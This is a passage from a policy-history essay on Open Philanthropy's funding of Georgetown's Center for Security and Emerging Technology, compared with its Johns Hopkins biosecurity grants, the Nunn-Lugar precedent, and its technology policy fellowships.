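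Officials would have to trust those advisers, so the choice of founder mattered a great deal. The founder, Jason Matheny, had been Assistant Director of National Intelligence and run the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), the US intelligence community's research organization. He was also a member of the National Security Commission on AI, which Congress created in 2018. Open Philanthropy asked leaders in defence, intelligence and policymaking about him, agreeing not to name them, and concluded that they considered him well informed and credible. It also thought he shared its interest in doing as much good as possible with limited money. He had co-founded the non-profit New Harvest, worked for many years in global health, and contributed to a World Bank publication on which diseases to tackle first.

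Most of the founding team had similar government experience. William Hannas had been the CIA's main analyst of Chinese science and technology at its open-source branch. Dewey Murdick had worked at IARPA and the Department of Homeland Security, James Baker had been chief judge of the US military's highest appeals court, and Michael Sulmeyer had planned cyber policy at the Pentagon. Helen Toner had been a senior research analyst at Open Philanthropy, then studied Chinese AI in Beijing. Open Philanthropy expected "safety-conscious" advice from this group, although none of the seven short biographies it printed mentions work on AI accidents.

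The center's three main goals were to assess technology around the world, especially in countries of interest to American policymakers, to write reports and briefings with practical policy options, and to prepare people for important policy jobs. Open Philanthropy made the grant partly because it hoped officials would take accidents and catastrophic risk seriously, but the center's stated goals did not mention these risks or commit it to working on them.

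Open Philanthropy listed four risks:

- The benefits and risks of advanced AI were speculative and poorly understood, so useful advice might not yet be possible.
- By drawing attention to the connection between AI and security, the center could bring on regulation too early and do harm. Open Philanthropy believed that CSET shared its caution about this.
- The case for the grant relied heavily on Matheny. If he left, Open Philanthropy would "need to reconsider" its support for the center's plans.
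- Any new organization faces problems that nobody anticipates.

It nevertheless called the grant "an excellent bet" under its "hits-based" approach, which accepts many failures in return for a few large successes.

### Danzig's warning about superiority

Open Philanthropy said it shared a view set out in CNAS's *Technology Roulette* (2018). Richard Danzig, a former Secretary of the Navy, wrote this report for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, and Open Philanthropy funded outreach about it. Danzig accepted that the American military had good reasons to seek better technology than its adversaries. He denied that superiority was the same as security, and his argument runs as follows:

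1. A strong reason for seeking superiority is that it deters attacks.
2. Deterrence discourages people who intend harm, but it does not prevent accidents.
3. Complex, opaque and novel technologies that interact with one another will produce accidents, sabotage and emergent effects. An emergent effect is one that appears in the whole system but not in any single part.
4. Other countries almost always acquire a new technology soon after its inventors do, and they are likely to take less care with it.
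5. Progress towards superiority therefore tends to increase the risk of losing control.

Danzig thought nobody could reliably estimate this risk and saw no way to eliminate it. He also expected little benefit from the usual safeguard of keeping a human "in the loop" to supervise the machine. He recommended that the military plan for accidents as seriously as it plans for attacks, and design systems that can fail without disaster. His most demanding recommendation was that the United States help its opponents keep control of their own technology, through shared reporting systems, joint contingency plans, norms and treaties.

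Open Philanthropy thought that some of the most important risks from AI were accidents and emergent effects, such as an arms race, or a first strike by a state that fears losing its weapons if it waits. It wrote that the "single-minded pursuit of technological superiority" could make these risks much worse, and it thought that officials in national security and foreign policy often focused too much on superiority. Its grant to the center was meant to change how they thought.

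*Technology Roulette* covers synthetic biology along with AI and autonomous systems, and it lists pathogens among the things a foreign country might accidentally release, creating a problem for the United States. However, Danzig drew his lessons from nuclear weapons, aviation and digital systems, not from public health. The paper, which Open Philanthropy cited in making its main AI policy grant, therefore treats biological and AI risks as similar problems of military technology, a different tradition from that of the Johns Hopkins center.

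### How the grant compares with the Johns Hopkins grant

| Feature | Johns Hopkins, January 2017 | Georgetown, January 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| Grantee | A center founded in 1998 | A new center |
| Amount | $16 million over three years | $55 million over five years |
| Average per year | $5.3 million | $11 million |
| Main audience | Officials in health, preparedness and biodefence | Officials in defence, intelligence and foreign policy |
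| Work on catastrophic risk | About one-third of the total planned | No share stated |
| Funder's view of the field | It neglects the worst case, but its ordinary work helps to prevent it | It overvalues superiority, which can make the worst case more likely |
| Main reservation about the grantee | It might choose projects the funder valued less | It might prompt early regulation or lose its founder |

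The Georgetown grant was about twice as large per year as the Johns Hopkins grant. All of it went to new activity, whereas half of the Johns Hopkins grant replaced income that center had lost or would give up. Open Philanthropy said the Georgetown grant was large partly because a new center needs a long commitment. Open Philanthropy became an even more dominant funder at Georgetown than at Johns Hopkins. CSET (2023) listed its donors in bands, with Open Philanthropy above $100 million and nobody else above $6 million. Even if every other donor gave the maximum for its band, Open Philanthropy had supplied more than four-fifths of the money.

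Open Philanthropy wanted its Johns Hopkins grant to free staff from chasing government contracts. When it gave CSET more money in 2021, Murdick, by then the director, similarly praised funding that let researchers choose the most important topics "without being wedded to short-term project deliverables", according to CSET. At both centers, Open Philanthropy was also paying people whom officials already trusted, so that they would bring an unusual worry into an established field. But it wanted the Johns Hopkins center to do advocacy, whereas CSET's *Funding Policy* rules out lobbying and advocating for policies. CSET's researchers may still give their own assessments of what would promote security.

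The biggest difference concerns work unrelated to catastrophe. Open Philanthropy could accept the Johns Hopkins center spending two-thirds of its effort on general preparedness because it thought this work also helped against catastrophes. If the overlap turns out to be small, the funder has wasted some money but probably done no harm.

Ordinary security work on AI may do harm, by Open Philanthropy's own reasoning. If a think tank helps an army adopt AI faster, the army gains, but more complex systems come into use, rivals hurry to match them, and accidents become more likely. This is a case of sign uncertainty, which means not knowing whether reaching a policy goal would do good or harm. Gregory Lewis's option of "buying the index", or supporting a whole field and accepting the spillover, makes sense only if the spillover is good. In AI security, Open Philanthropy had to hope that the center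 would change its audience's priorities, which is harder than supporting work officials already wanted.

### Matheny and the Center for Biosecurity

Before he founded CSET, Open Philanthropy's main AI think tank, Matheny worked at the Johns Hopkins center, the funder's main biosecurity grantee. He was there before he joined IARPA, when the center was part of UPMC and called the Center for Biosecurity. He also holds a master's degree in public health and a doctorate from Johns Hopkins University, though the center was still part of UPMC when he finished his 2013 thesis on the cost of developing drugs. According to CSET's *Former IARPA Head Lands Three New White House Tech Roles*, he served on White House committees on both AI and biosecurity.

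Matheny may have copied something from the biosecurity center, where he had seen how a small research group can become a trusted adviser to government. His time there may also help explain why he took catastrophic risks from technology seriously. It does not show that he designed CSET on that model or that Open Philanthropy picked him because of it. Open Philanthropy described his qualifications at some length, including his work in global health, but left out the Center for Biosecurity. By contrast, its account of the 2017 grant drew heavily on Jaime Yassif's good opinion of the center, where she had been a fellow. The community of people who worry about extreme risks is also small, so one person could easily be connected to both centers by chance. Better evidence would be a planning document or an interview in which Matheny or the funder named the biosecurity center as a template.

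His time in intelligence seems to have had a clearer influence on CSET. Murdick had also come from IARPA, and CSET built its reputation on large datasets and translations of foreign documents, much as an open-source intelligence office would. By the end of 2023 it had translated 510 documents and made 192 of them public, including China's 14th Five-Year Plan and Russia's national AI strategy.

### The grants of 2021 and the founder's departure

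Open Philanthropy increased its support three times after the founding grant.

| Award | Amount | Open Philanthropy programme |
|---|---|---|
| January 2019 | $55,000,000 | Advanced AI |
| January 2021 | $8,000,000 | Advanced AI |
| August 2021 | $38,920,000 | Advanced AI |
| After August 2021 | $3,330,000 | Biosecurity |
| **Total** | **$105,250,000** | |

In 2021, CSET announced a $42 million funding increase, which probably combines the August grant with the smaller biosecurity grant. It said the increase brought its total funding for 2019 to 2025 to more than $100 million. The figures in the table average about $15 million a year over those seven years.

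The biosecurity grant paid for a study of how much life sciences research could be misused and how risky it is. Open Philanthropy credits the grant to Andrew Snyder-Beattie, who had handled the 2019 Johns Hopkins renewal. CSET later published a survey of worldwide gain-of-function research, which gives organisms new or stronger abilities. The biosecurity and AI programmes overlapped here, but the biosecurity staff were using an institution that the AI programme had built.

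Good Ventures still described CSET as Matheny's organization when it recorded the $8 million grant of January 2021. He left two months later for the Biden White House. FedScoop reported that he held three posts there on technology and national security, as a deputy assistant to the president, a deputy director of the White House science office, and a coordinator for the National Security Council. Murdick became CSET's interim director and later took the job permanently. Matheny became head of the RAND Corporation in 2022.

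Open Philanthropy had said that Matheny's departure would make it reconsider its support. Five months after he left, it gave another $38.9 million, about $13 million a year compared with $11 million a year in the founding grant. Good Ventures' brief *Center for Security and Emerging Technology — General Support (August 2021)* mentions neither his departure nor a review. The founding grant still had more than two years to run, so Open Philanthropy did not have to decide then. It may have reviewed the center privately and liked what it found. Luke Muehlhauser investigated both grants, and Murdick belonged to the founding team that Open Philanthropy had praised. Without a published account, outsiders can't tell how seriously it took its condition.

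The departure also served one of the center's goals, preparing people for important policy jobs. By late 2021 other former staff were working at the National Security Council, at the White House science office and in Congress. Murdick told The Hoya, Georgetown's student newspaper, that the first grant had been "basically a risk" and the new money was a validation. He was the recipient, so his view deserves somewhat less weight, but the funder was clearly satisfied, since it added about two-thirds to its earlier funding after the founder left.

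CSET then grew from more than 50 full-time staff in 2021 to 63 in 2023. Murdick left in 2025, and Helen Toner became interim executive director on 2 September (CSET, *Helen Toner Named Interim Executive Director*, 2025). She was still interim director when she testified to the Senate Judiciary Committee in April 2026. Toner had been an analyst at Open Philanthropy, which created the center.

The center's sources of money have changed more than its leadership. In 2023 Murdick planned to diversify the funding, but replacing Open Philanthropy was going to be difficult. The Hewlett Foundation's *Georgetown University* records a one-year grant of $275,000 in October 2024, about 2 per cent of what Open Philanthropy's August 2021 grant provided annually. CSET's *2025 Annual Report* (2026) lists the year's donors, and Open Philanthropy is not among them, though payments from earlier grants may have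 continued. Craig Falls and Google.org gave $1 million or more each. Danzig, Apple, Nvidia and the defence contractor Leidos gave smaller amounts. Companies that make AI products or supply the military now help to fund a center that studies AI and the military, which poses a different threat to its independence than reliance on one foundation.

### What the center published

CSET had produced more than 120 reports by late 2021 and more than 250 by the end of 2023. Its best-known work was on computer chips. CSET says its research was the first to highlight how important advanced chips are to AI and to American economic and national security. It mapped the supply chain and identified the manufacturing equipment that China could not easily replace. CSET says this work helped lay the groundwork for the CHIPS and Science Act of 2022, which allocated billions of dollars to secure American access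 to chips. It also says the work informed several administrations' thinking about restricting China's access to the equipment. On 7 October 2022 the Biden administration restricted exports of the advanced chips themselves. CSET then examined whether China could get around the controls by renting the same chips through cloud-computing companies.

These are CSET's own claims, and "helped to inform" is as hard to test here as it was for the Johns Hopkins center. Some influence is plausible because the subject was specialized when CSET took it up. But pandemic shortages then made chips front-page news, and Congress would probably have acted in some form without a think tank. CSET could have had influence through people as well as papers, since its founder was coordinating technology policy at the White House while officials were considering these questions.

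CSET's annual reports give a rough idea of how much of its work addressed the concerns that had led Open Philanthropy to fund it. In 2023 it organized its research along five lines:

- Assessment, which studies how AI systems fail and how tests, standards and rules could prevent it
- Applications, on how the United States and its allies can use AI
- Compete, on innovation, export controls and national power
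- Workforce, on training and immigration
- Peer-Watch, on how China and other countries acquire technology

Only the Assessment line is mainly about accidents. CSET featured four reports that year. One proposed a way to define and classify the harms that AI systems cause, and the others covered American investment in Chinese AI companies, technology firms' part in the war in Ukraine, and purchases of AI by the American and Chinese militaries. CSET's *2024 Annual Report* (2025) lists the year's four most-read pieces, which covered how language models work, the US Army's use of AI, Chinese views of AI warfare, and the chips made by the Chinese company Huawei. Toner's letter in the report on 2025 sets out four priorities for 2026: the American and Chinese technology industries, responsible use of AI for national security, a project to organize scientific data, and the security and governance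 of the most advanced AI.

By these counts, between none and a quarter of CSET's work concerned accidents and serious AI risk. The Johns Hopkins center planned to devote a third of its work to catastrophic risk, and its 2018 annual report suggested a similar share. The comparison is rough, because an annual report is a kind of advertisement and CSET will have featured work that officials liked. Much of CSET's other work was ordinary policy work with little bearing on rivalry between states, such as cybersecurity training and the job market for AI specialists.

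The counts also exclude CSET's grants to outside researchers, which have funded technical work on making general-purpose AI systems behave as intended and on protecting them from attack. In 2024 one grantee, the non-profit OpenMined, ran a test in which the British government examined a model from the AI company Anthropic without compromising the company's secrets. CSET held a workshop with Google DeepMind in 2023 on the risks of the most advanced systems, another in 2024 on AI agents, which act on a user's behalf with little supervision, and one in 2025 on AI systems that do AI research. That last subject is close to the reason Open Philanthropy became interested in AI, because such systems could speed up their own improvement.

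Open Philanthropy had worried that regulation might come too early and get too much attention, but the large federal measures that CSET links to its work were subsidies and export controls, not rules for AI developers. In 2024, CSET's governance researchers studied how agencies could deal with AI safety under existing law instead of waiting for comprehensive federal regulation. By 2025, some of the center's staff were more worried about too little attention to regulation than too much. When Congress considered a ban on state AI laws that year, three CSET analysts opposed it, arguing that governance was necessary for both innovation and national security.

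### Whether the security framing worked against the funder

Danzig's argument supports a serious objection to the center. If officials already care too much about superiority, a think tank that answers their questions about China is likely to make them care more. CSET says its research agenda comes partly from questions that policymakers send in. In 2025 its Applications team examined nearly 3,000 Chinese military contract awards related to AI. The resulting report was the basis for a conference called "China's AI Leap", where the chairman of the House committee on China gave the keynote. CSET's spring symposium that year was called "How the U.S. Wins the Global Tech Competition". Another team warned that China could threaten American leadership and was aggressively pursuing artificial general intelligence, AI that could match people across most kinds of mental work.

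Such findings can be accurate and still encourage an arms race, a danger Open Philanthropy named in 2019. They also make Danzig's most demanding recommendation harder to follow, because a government that sees China's AI programme mainly as a threat will be reluctant to help China run it safely. Elbe saw a similar dilemma in the campaign to treat AIDS as a security issue, where the language that won attention could also put military and intelligence bodies in charge of the problem. The danger may be greater for AI, because even an army that distributes medicine badly helps fight the disease, while one that buys more AI adds to the risk that worried Open Philanthropy.

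CSET's *Outpaced*, published in August 2026, recommends reforming the security approval process for federal computer systems so that American technology reaches "warfighters faster and securely". The report accepts the military's goal of adopting technology sooner, a goal that Danzig had asked the same audience to question.

The first argument in the center's defence is that officials listen to people who help with their problems. A center that spoke only about accidents might have had no audience when accidents became urgent. The Johns Hopkins center's ordinary work probably gave it access in the same way. People in national security also held more varied views than the objection implies. A retired vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff and officials from IARPA and the Pentagon's research agency spoke at the CNAS launch of Danzig's report, so the center could expect some officials to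 listen to the same message.

Accurate research can also calm a rivalry, because officials who overestimate a rival may race harder than they need to. Sam Bresnick, a CSET researcher, found in 2024 that China faced significant technological obstacles in building AI-enabled military systems. Another report that year challenged the conventional view of what happens when scientists based in the United States return to China. The center has also studied automation bias, people's tendency to trust a machine's judgement too much, which is relevant to Danzig's doubt about keeping a human in the loop.

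The chip controls can even be defended on Danzig's terms. His argument assumes that rivals soon acquire whatever the United States invents. If export controls delay that, fewer governments will operate the most powerful systems, and the leading country will have more time to make its own safe. In November 2025 Hanna Dohmen, a CSET analyst, told CNBC that China's chip manufacturing still lagged significantly because of American and allied controls. But CSET's work on Huawei describes how that company's AI chips tested the limits of the controls, and its supply-chain data show where China has made progress. If the delay is short, the controls will have gained little time and added to the hostility that makes cooperation on safety difficult. Whether the center's most influential work served the funder's purpose therefore depends mainly on how long the delay can last.

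The defence based on access holds only if the center uses that access to raise the neglected subject, and there is little evidence that it changed security officials' minds about accidents. CSET's annual reports describe many briefings and citations but give few examples of an official who became more cautious as a result. Toner wrote in her letter that the automation of AI research, though central to discussions among people in the industry, was "largely absent from policy conversations". The topic is new, so its absence is weak evidence against the center, but Open Philanthropy had created CSET to fill this kind of gap.

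## Nuclear threat reduction, the precedent Open Philanthropy named for AI policy

Luke Muehlhauser, who investigated the Georgetown grant, opened his 2020 overview of Open Philanthropy's AI governance grants with the effort to secure Soviet nuclear weapons after 1991. That example, from arms control rather than health security, is the most direct evidence of what kind of success the funder hoped to repeat.

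### Carnegie, MacArthur and the Nunn-Lugar Act

According to Muehlhauser, the Soviet Union in 1991 had more than 27,000 nuclear weapons and over 600 metric tons of fissile material, and more than a million of its citizens worked at nuclear facilities. The state was falling apart, and American officials feared that weapons, material or experts would end up with terrorists or hostile governments. Dick Cheney, then Secretary of Defense, pointed out that if the Soviets kept control of 99 per cent of about 25,000 weapons, as many as 250 could still go missing.

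Two American foundations, Carnegie and MacArthur, paid for a Prevention of Proliferation Task Force. Ash Carter, then at Harvard, and his colleagues wrote its report, *Soviet Nuclear Fission*, which warned that turmoil in Soviet society would affect the system for controlling the country's nuclear weapons. Shortly before publication, Carnegie's president arranged for them to brief two senators, the Democrat Sam Nunn and the Republican Richard Lugar. Carter stayed afterward to draft the bill with the senators' aides. Nunn later said the report had an "astounding effect", and that he and Lugar built a consensus among senators within three or four weeks.

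The Nunn-Lugar Act provided hundreds of millions of dollars and scientific expertise to help former Soviet states decommission their stockpiles. By 2013 the programme had eliminated more than 7,600 warheads and 926 intercontinental missiles. It also helped a rival keep control of its own dangerous technology, as Richard Danzig would later ask the American military to do, but that rival had just collapsed and needed the money.

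The foundations' share of the credit is uncertain. According to a book Carter wrote with William Perry, which Muehlhauser quotes in a footnote, Nunn, Lugar and their staff were already working on a similar scheme when Carter came to see them. The foundations' money may therefore have sped up and improved a law that would have passed without it. The money was probably still well spent, because speed mattered while the Soviet state was dissolving.

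Muehlhauser offered the story only as an example of technology governance having a large impact by reducing a catastrophic risk. He said he was not suggesting that AI risks resemble "loose nukes" or that aggressive arms control for AI was urgent. He conceded that Open Philanthropy might never fund anything in AI governance as important as the work behind the Act, but said it would take that chance because so much could depend on AI. He used the precedent to justify funding policy work with long odds of success, not to choose which policies to support.

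### Sign uncertainty

In 1991, few people thought that securing stray nuclear warheads would make the world more dangerous. Muehlhauser thought AI policy had few goals as clear as that. Tighter regulation in the United States and Europe might reduce catastrophic risk, or let countries with lower safety standards take the lead in AI. Faster AI development might make politics less zero-sum, or leave too little time to make powerful systems safe. He called this uncertainty about whether a policy would help or harm "sign uncertainty."

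He explained the cost of this with two imaginary grants of $1 million, measured in units of social benefit.

| Grant | No effect | +100 units | −100 units | Expected value | Cost per unit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Can only help or fail | 60% | 40% | 0% | 40 | $25,000 |
| Can also do harm | 40% | 40% | 20% | 20 | $50,000 |

The expected value of a grant is the sum of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. That is 0.4 × 100 = 40 for the first grant and 0.4 × 100 − 0.2 × 100 = 20 for the second. The second grant is twice as likely to do great good as great harm, but its expected value is half that of the first. If the possible harm were 200 units instead of 100, the second grant's expected value would be zero. A hits-based funder can accept the first grant, but the chance of harm can push the second below the return the funder requires.

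Muehlhauser wrote that he encountered this problem more often in AI governance than in some of Open Philanthropy's other areas. He gave technical research on making AI systems behave as intended as an example of an easier area, and did not mention biosecurity.

He later changed his own mind about one group of policies. In *12 Tentative Ideas for US AI Policy*, Muehlhauser (2023) listed policies that he thought would probably reduce the risk, such as licences for developing the most powerful models. In a footnote, he discussed "US boosting" measures, including subsidies for making semiconductors. He had weakly favoured them a year earlier, but by April 2023 he weakly expected them to do net harm, partly because they could bring transformative AI sooner. He added that more analysis could change his mind again.

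CSET claims some credit for the CHIPS and Science Act of 2022, which provides such subsidies, and counts it among its proudest achievements. If CSET is right about its influence, and Muehlhauser, who investigated the grant to CSET, was right in 2023 that the law was mildly harmful, then Open Philanthropy's main AI policy grant helped to pass a harmful law, as in his second imaginary grant. Both conditions are doubtful, and Muehlhauser stressed that his opinions were tentative and not Open Philanthropy's. He saw arguments for and against export controls on chips, CSET's other well-known subject, but thought they might be a necessary complement to some of the policies he favoured.

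Other people working on AI governance also lacked clear goals. The *Survey on intermediate goals in AI governance* went to 229 people in October and November 2022 whom its organizers believed to be knowledgeable, and 107 replied. The organizers cited Muehlhauser's posts on the lack of strategic clarity and asked how respondents would feel about funding for each of 53 possible goals.

### Did AI policy have an equivalent of ordinary preparedness?

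The health-security grants mostly avoided this problem. Open Philanthropy let the Johns Hopkins center spend about two-thirds of its effort on general preparedness because it thought that work was useful in any case. Millett and Snyder-Beattie similarly expected that bringing health systems up to international standards would help whether an outbreak began naturally, by accident or on purpose. Such co-benefits improve the outcome Muehlhauser called "no effect". If a preparedness grant produces, say, 10 units of ordinary benefit even when it does nothing about catastrophe, its expected value is 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 100, or 46.

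That comparison is a little too favorable to health security. Research that makes viruses more dangerous in order to study them could cause the pandemic it is meant to prevent, and critics of treating health as a security issue think that narrow outbreak programmes take staff from other care. But better laboratories and faster disease reports are rarely harmful in themselves, and most of the center's general work was on improvements like these.

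Muehlhauser's 2020 post described four kinds of grant that Open Philanthropy preferred because it was unsure which goals to pursue:

- research into how AI may develop and which policy goals would help, for example at the Centre for the Governance of AI, then part of Oxford University;
- work on the few goals it had come to favour, such as methods for gaining high assurance, meaning strong grounds for confidence that an advanced system will work as intended;
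- scholarships, career advice and other ways of bringing capable people into the field;
- training and advice for governments and companies, including the grants to CSET and the Wilson Center, a Washington think tank.

Research and training come closest to preparedness because they can remain useful whichever policies turn out to be right. But they have no everyday benefit comparable to diagnosing a hospital patient's pneumonia sooner, and a well-trained official can still choose a harmful policy.

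Armies, hospitals and banks benefit from work on assurance because they all want software that works. In 2019 CSET recommended that NIST, the US standards agency, create a national test bed for AI and develop technical standards for safety and reliability. Toner expected such standards to help people deploy AI in important settings. Someone who thinks AI is already spreading too fast could see that as a drawback, so it is somewhat uncertain whether even this goal is good overall. In his 2023 list, Muehlhauser similarly warned that if a government specifies its funding for safety research too loosely, the money can widen the gap between what AI systems can do and people's ability to align and evaluate them.

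The best match on his list is research on defensive information security, which would make it harder to steal powerful models. He wrote that "even the broadest funding strategy would help," which is close to the reasoning behind the Johns Hopkins grant. Such research would also protect companies and governments from ordinary theft.

Open Philanthropy did not extend this reasoning to AI regulation in general. *Our Approach to AI Safety and Security*, a 2025 account by two of its leaders, Berger and Oehlsen, says that proposed rules aimed at smaller harms often seemed too restrictive to them, and that they were typically sceptical of regulation that would not reduce the worst risks. A supporter of ordinary regulation could reply with the shared-systems argument from biosecurity, that an agency that learns to test medical or hiring software gains staff and legal powers it would need for more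 dangerous systems. This argument has some merit, but regulation is harder to undo than a disease laboratory, and a badly designed rule can last for decades. The funder's different standards for the two fields are therefore consistent with its view of the risks, but they mean that it did not apply the central argument of its biosecurity grants to AI policy.

### The models that staff and grantees named

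Open Philanthropy had studied philanthropic successes before it wrote about Nunn-Lugar. Coefficient Giving says that in its early years it wanted to learn what great philanthropy looks like to shape its strategy, found surprisingly little research, and so commissioned historians. Open Philanthropy lists two case studies on nuclear subjects by the historian Paul Rubinson, one on nonproliferation and threat reduction and the other on the Pugwash conferences, where scientists from both sides of the Cold War met to discuss world affairs. Nuclear threat reduction was thus an established example for the funder, beyond its use in one post.

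CSET's founders looked to the same period. In the interview *Helen Toner on the new 30-person research group in DC* (Wiblin and Harris, 2019), Robert Wiblin asked Toner for past successes that CSET could learn from. She answered that the "go-to example" was the RAND Corporation in the early Cold War, when its researchers worked out what nuclear weapons implied for deterrence.

In the same conversation, Toner said that CSET had considered working on biotechnology but decided against it because the Johns Hopkins center was "doing really excellent work" and CSET did not want to step on its toes. Her answer shows that CSET's founders knew and admired the center. It also suggests that they saw it as an organization with its own field, though they could also have used it as a model.

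When Muehlhauser proposed in 2023 that AI companies report incidents, he compared the idea to incident reporting in aviation and to data breach rules. Berger and Oehlsen contrasted AI safety with climate science, which has tens of thousands of researchers, and with nuclear safety, which has decades of institutional knowledge. In their essay, they discuss biology mainly as something AI could help people misuse.

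None of the funder's published explanations discussed here, including Open Philanthropy's account of the Georgetown grant, Muehlhauser's posts of 2020 and 2023, and Berger and Oehlsen's essay, names the biosecurity programme as a model for AI policy. These are a small part of what the funder's staff and grantees have written and said over ten years, and most were written to justify grants to the public. An internal memo or an obscure interview could still contain the comparison. But the staff readily named other precedents, so their failure to name their own biosecurity grants is some evidence that those grants were not a model.

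### Copying, shared beliefs or ordinary practice

Open Philanthropy's AI and biosecurity programmes developed side by side, so the timing is weaker evidence than it first seems that one copied the other. It began funding AI safety in 2015, before its first grant to the Johns Hopkins center in October 2016. Muehlhauser listed 37 grants that Open Philanthropy made from 2015 to 2020 at least partly for their effect on AI governance, and estimated that 22 were almost entirely for that purpose. Nine of the 22 went to four established policy institutions: the Center for a New American Security, the Wilson Center, the Center for Strategic and International Studies, and RAND. The first of the nine, for Danzig's work, dates from 2017, the same year as the $16 million Johns Hopkins grant.

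When Open Philanthropy funded CSET in January 2019, the large Johns Hopkins grant was only two years old. There was little evidence yet that it had changed policy, so the funder had only a short record to use as a model.

Shared people and beliefs explain more. The same funder, which cared about catastrophe for longtermist reasons, ran both programmes and gave Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute grants for work on several such risks. Matheny had links to both centers, and he spoke at EA Global's *Government Driven Science & Technology* (2016) two months before the Johns Hopkins center's first grant. In ChinaTalk's *Helen Toner Takes the Reins at CSET* (2025), the host, Jordan Schneider, suggested that CSET exists only because of Matheny, since the funders weren't thinking about China's progress in AI and needed someone they trusted to persuade them. Toner did not confirm this, though Open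 Philanthropy's emphasis on Matheny in 2019 is consistent with it.

However, shared beliefs don't explain why most of the grantees were funded. In *A personal take on longtermist AI governance*, published in July 2021 as his own opinion, Muehlhauser wrote that the vast majority of the AI governance grants had supported people who, as far as he knew, were not sympathetic to longtermism and might never have heard of it. He said this was because very few sympathetic people had the right interests and skills. Toner told Schneider that she came from the AI safety community but that most of her team was not "AGI-pilled", slang for being convinced that human-level AI is near. The Johns Hopkins center had likewise cared less about global catastrophe than its funder did. Open Philanthropy funded people in both fields who did not fully share its worry, but in AI the shortage of sympathetic candidates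 would have led to the same result without any example to follow.

The form of the grants, a university center with flexible money and a training programme, is common in philanthropy. *New Report on Early Field Growth* (Muehlhauser 2017) examined how young fields such as bioethics, American geriatrics and the conservative legal movement had grown. Health security was not among the cases. According to Open Philanthropy's summary, Muehlhauser found that the obvious methods, including workshops, fellowships, professorships and centers, often work. Open Philanthropy also drew two lessons from its historical research that fit CSET well. Funders had surprisingly often led the creation of a successful new organization instead of backing someone else's plan, and they could help a young field grow before there was any political opening. One of Open Philanthropy's case studies, *The Founding of the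 Center for Global Development*, covers the creation of a think tank.

This explanation fits almost any grant to a think tank. It doesn't account for the more unusual feature of the Johns Hopkins and Georgetown grants, which is that the funder brought a neglected catastrophic danger into an established field through people whom officials already trusted. The Nunn-Lugar precedent does, because Carnegie and MacArthur had done the same in 1991, with Carter as the trusted expert and the Senate as the audience. The precedent is also directly connected to biosecurity, because Nunn later co-founded the Nuclear Threat Initiative, which helped to design the Global Health Security Index. Some of the resemblance between Open Philanthropy's two programmes may therefore come from their shared origins in nuclear policy.

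If AI policy funding had been copied from biosecurity, the two should show more specific similarities, such as a stated share of work for catastrophic risk or a study of how to present the worst case to sceptics. The Georgetown grant had no stated share. Both fields do have a special term for the extreme case, but Open Philanthropy introduced "transformative AI" in 2016, a year before the Johns Hopkins center published its definition of global catastrophic biological risks.

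## Fellowships that place biosecurity and AI specialists in government

Open Philanthropy also paid to train people in both fields, and a fellowship was the first thing it funded at the Johns Hopkins center. Five years later it started its own fellowship, which sent AI and biosecurity specialists to work in Congress, federal agencies and think tanks. That programme grew into the Horizon Institute for Public Service, a non-profit whose fellows in 2023 were working for senators preparing AI legislation. The fellowships help show whether biosecurity served as a model for AI, because Open Philanthropy named the programmes it was imitating.

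### The Emerging Leaders in Biosecurity Initiative

The center launched the Emerging Leaders in Biosecurity Initiative (ELBI) in 2012 with Defense Department money. The UPMC Center for Health Security (2016), as it was then called, described a competitive one-year programme for rising professionals from governments, companies, universities and non-governmental organizations in the United States, Britain, Canada and Australia. Fellows included biologists, physicians, veterinarians, journalists and emergency managers. The fellowship is part-time, so fellows keep their jobs. They attend workshops in Washington and elsewhere, meet senior experts and share their ideas with policymakers.

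When Open Philanthropy took over funding ELBI from the Defense Department in 2016, it said that the field lacked a way to produce leaders and that the small number of experts would limit its efforts to expand the field. It expected ELBI to bring in young people and connect specialists who seldom worked together. It also expected better government decisions, at first because fellows would bring new ideas to agency staff and later because some would rise to senior posts. The programme had no direct way to get fellows into those posts, since it did not place them in new jobs.

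The three-year grant of $2.7 million came to roughly $33,000 per fellow for about 28 fellows a year, including new events for former fellows. The center still named Open Philanthropy as ELBI's supporter in December 2025.

ELBI is highly competitive. The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security (2022) reported 228 applicants for 30 places after it opened the fellowship to nearly all countries. In 2023, the center reported that about 350 people had applied for the 30 places in the class of 2024. *Pandora Report*, published by George Mason University's biodefense programme, called ELBI the most prestigious fellowship in the profession in *Two Biodefense Students Earn Distinguished Fellowship* (2025), though the article was celebrating two of the programme's own students.

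The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security's *Center for Health Security announces fellows accepted to Emerging Leaders in Biosecurity* (2025) lists 25 fellows in the class of 2026 and their employers. Nine already worked for a government body or the European Commission, including the CDC, the State Department and the British Cabinet Office. Others came from the World Health Organization, RAND, MIT and a defence contractor. One came from AI policy, at the Centre for the Governance of AI.

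ELBI has more than 330 alumni. The center reports the sectors they work in, such as government, medicine and journalism, but not how many changed jobs after the fellowship. Jaime Yassif's path from fellow to Open Philanthropy and then NTI shows how the network can help a fellow's career. But an official who joins ELBI from the CDC already worked there, so the programme's effect on government is hard to measure.

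The center's Health Security Scholars programme comes closer to placing people in government because it pays for the policy work itself, but it is small. Open Philanthropy's May 2023 grant and the 2024 supplement recorded in Good Ventures' *John Hopkins Center for Health Security* (2024) total about $468,000, roughly a sixth of what Open Philanthropy spent on the first class of its own fellowship.

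### One fellowship for AI and biosecurity

In 2021 Open Philanthropy invited applications for a Technology Policy Fellowship in Washington, focused on AI and biotechnology. Luke Muehlhauser, who had investigated the CSET grants, was the program officer. Applicants did not need policy experience. The programme had three stages:

1. **Training.** Fellows bound for think tanks or executive agencies studied part-time for eight weeks, about seven hours a week, learning how government works and how to write for policymakers. Fellows bound for Congress trained full-time for three weeks.
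2. **Matching.** Staff coached the fellows and introduced them to hiring managers. Anyone who did not find a host within the matching period left the programme.
3. **Placement.** Fellows worked full-time for their hosts for six or 12 months, with the option of a second term.

In an Effective Altruism Forum post announcing the fellowship, Open Philanthropy said it would weigh "fit" and soft skills more heavily than knowledge, because it could teach people how congressional committees work but could not easily change their personalities. It also took a broad view of expertise, so someone with a career in health technology could usually claim experience relevant to AI or biosecurity.

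Fifteen people made up the first class, and the biographies that Open Philanthropy published give this division:

| Field | Think tanks | Executive branch | Congress | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 7 | 1 | 2 | 10 |
| Biosecurity | 3 | 2 | 0 | 5 |

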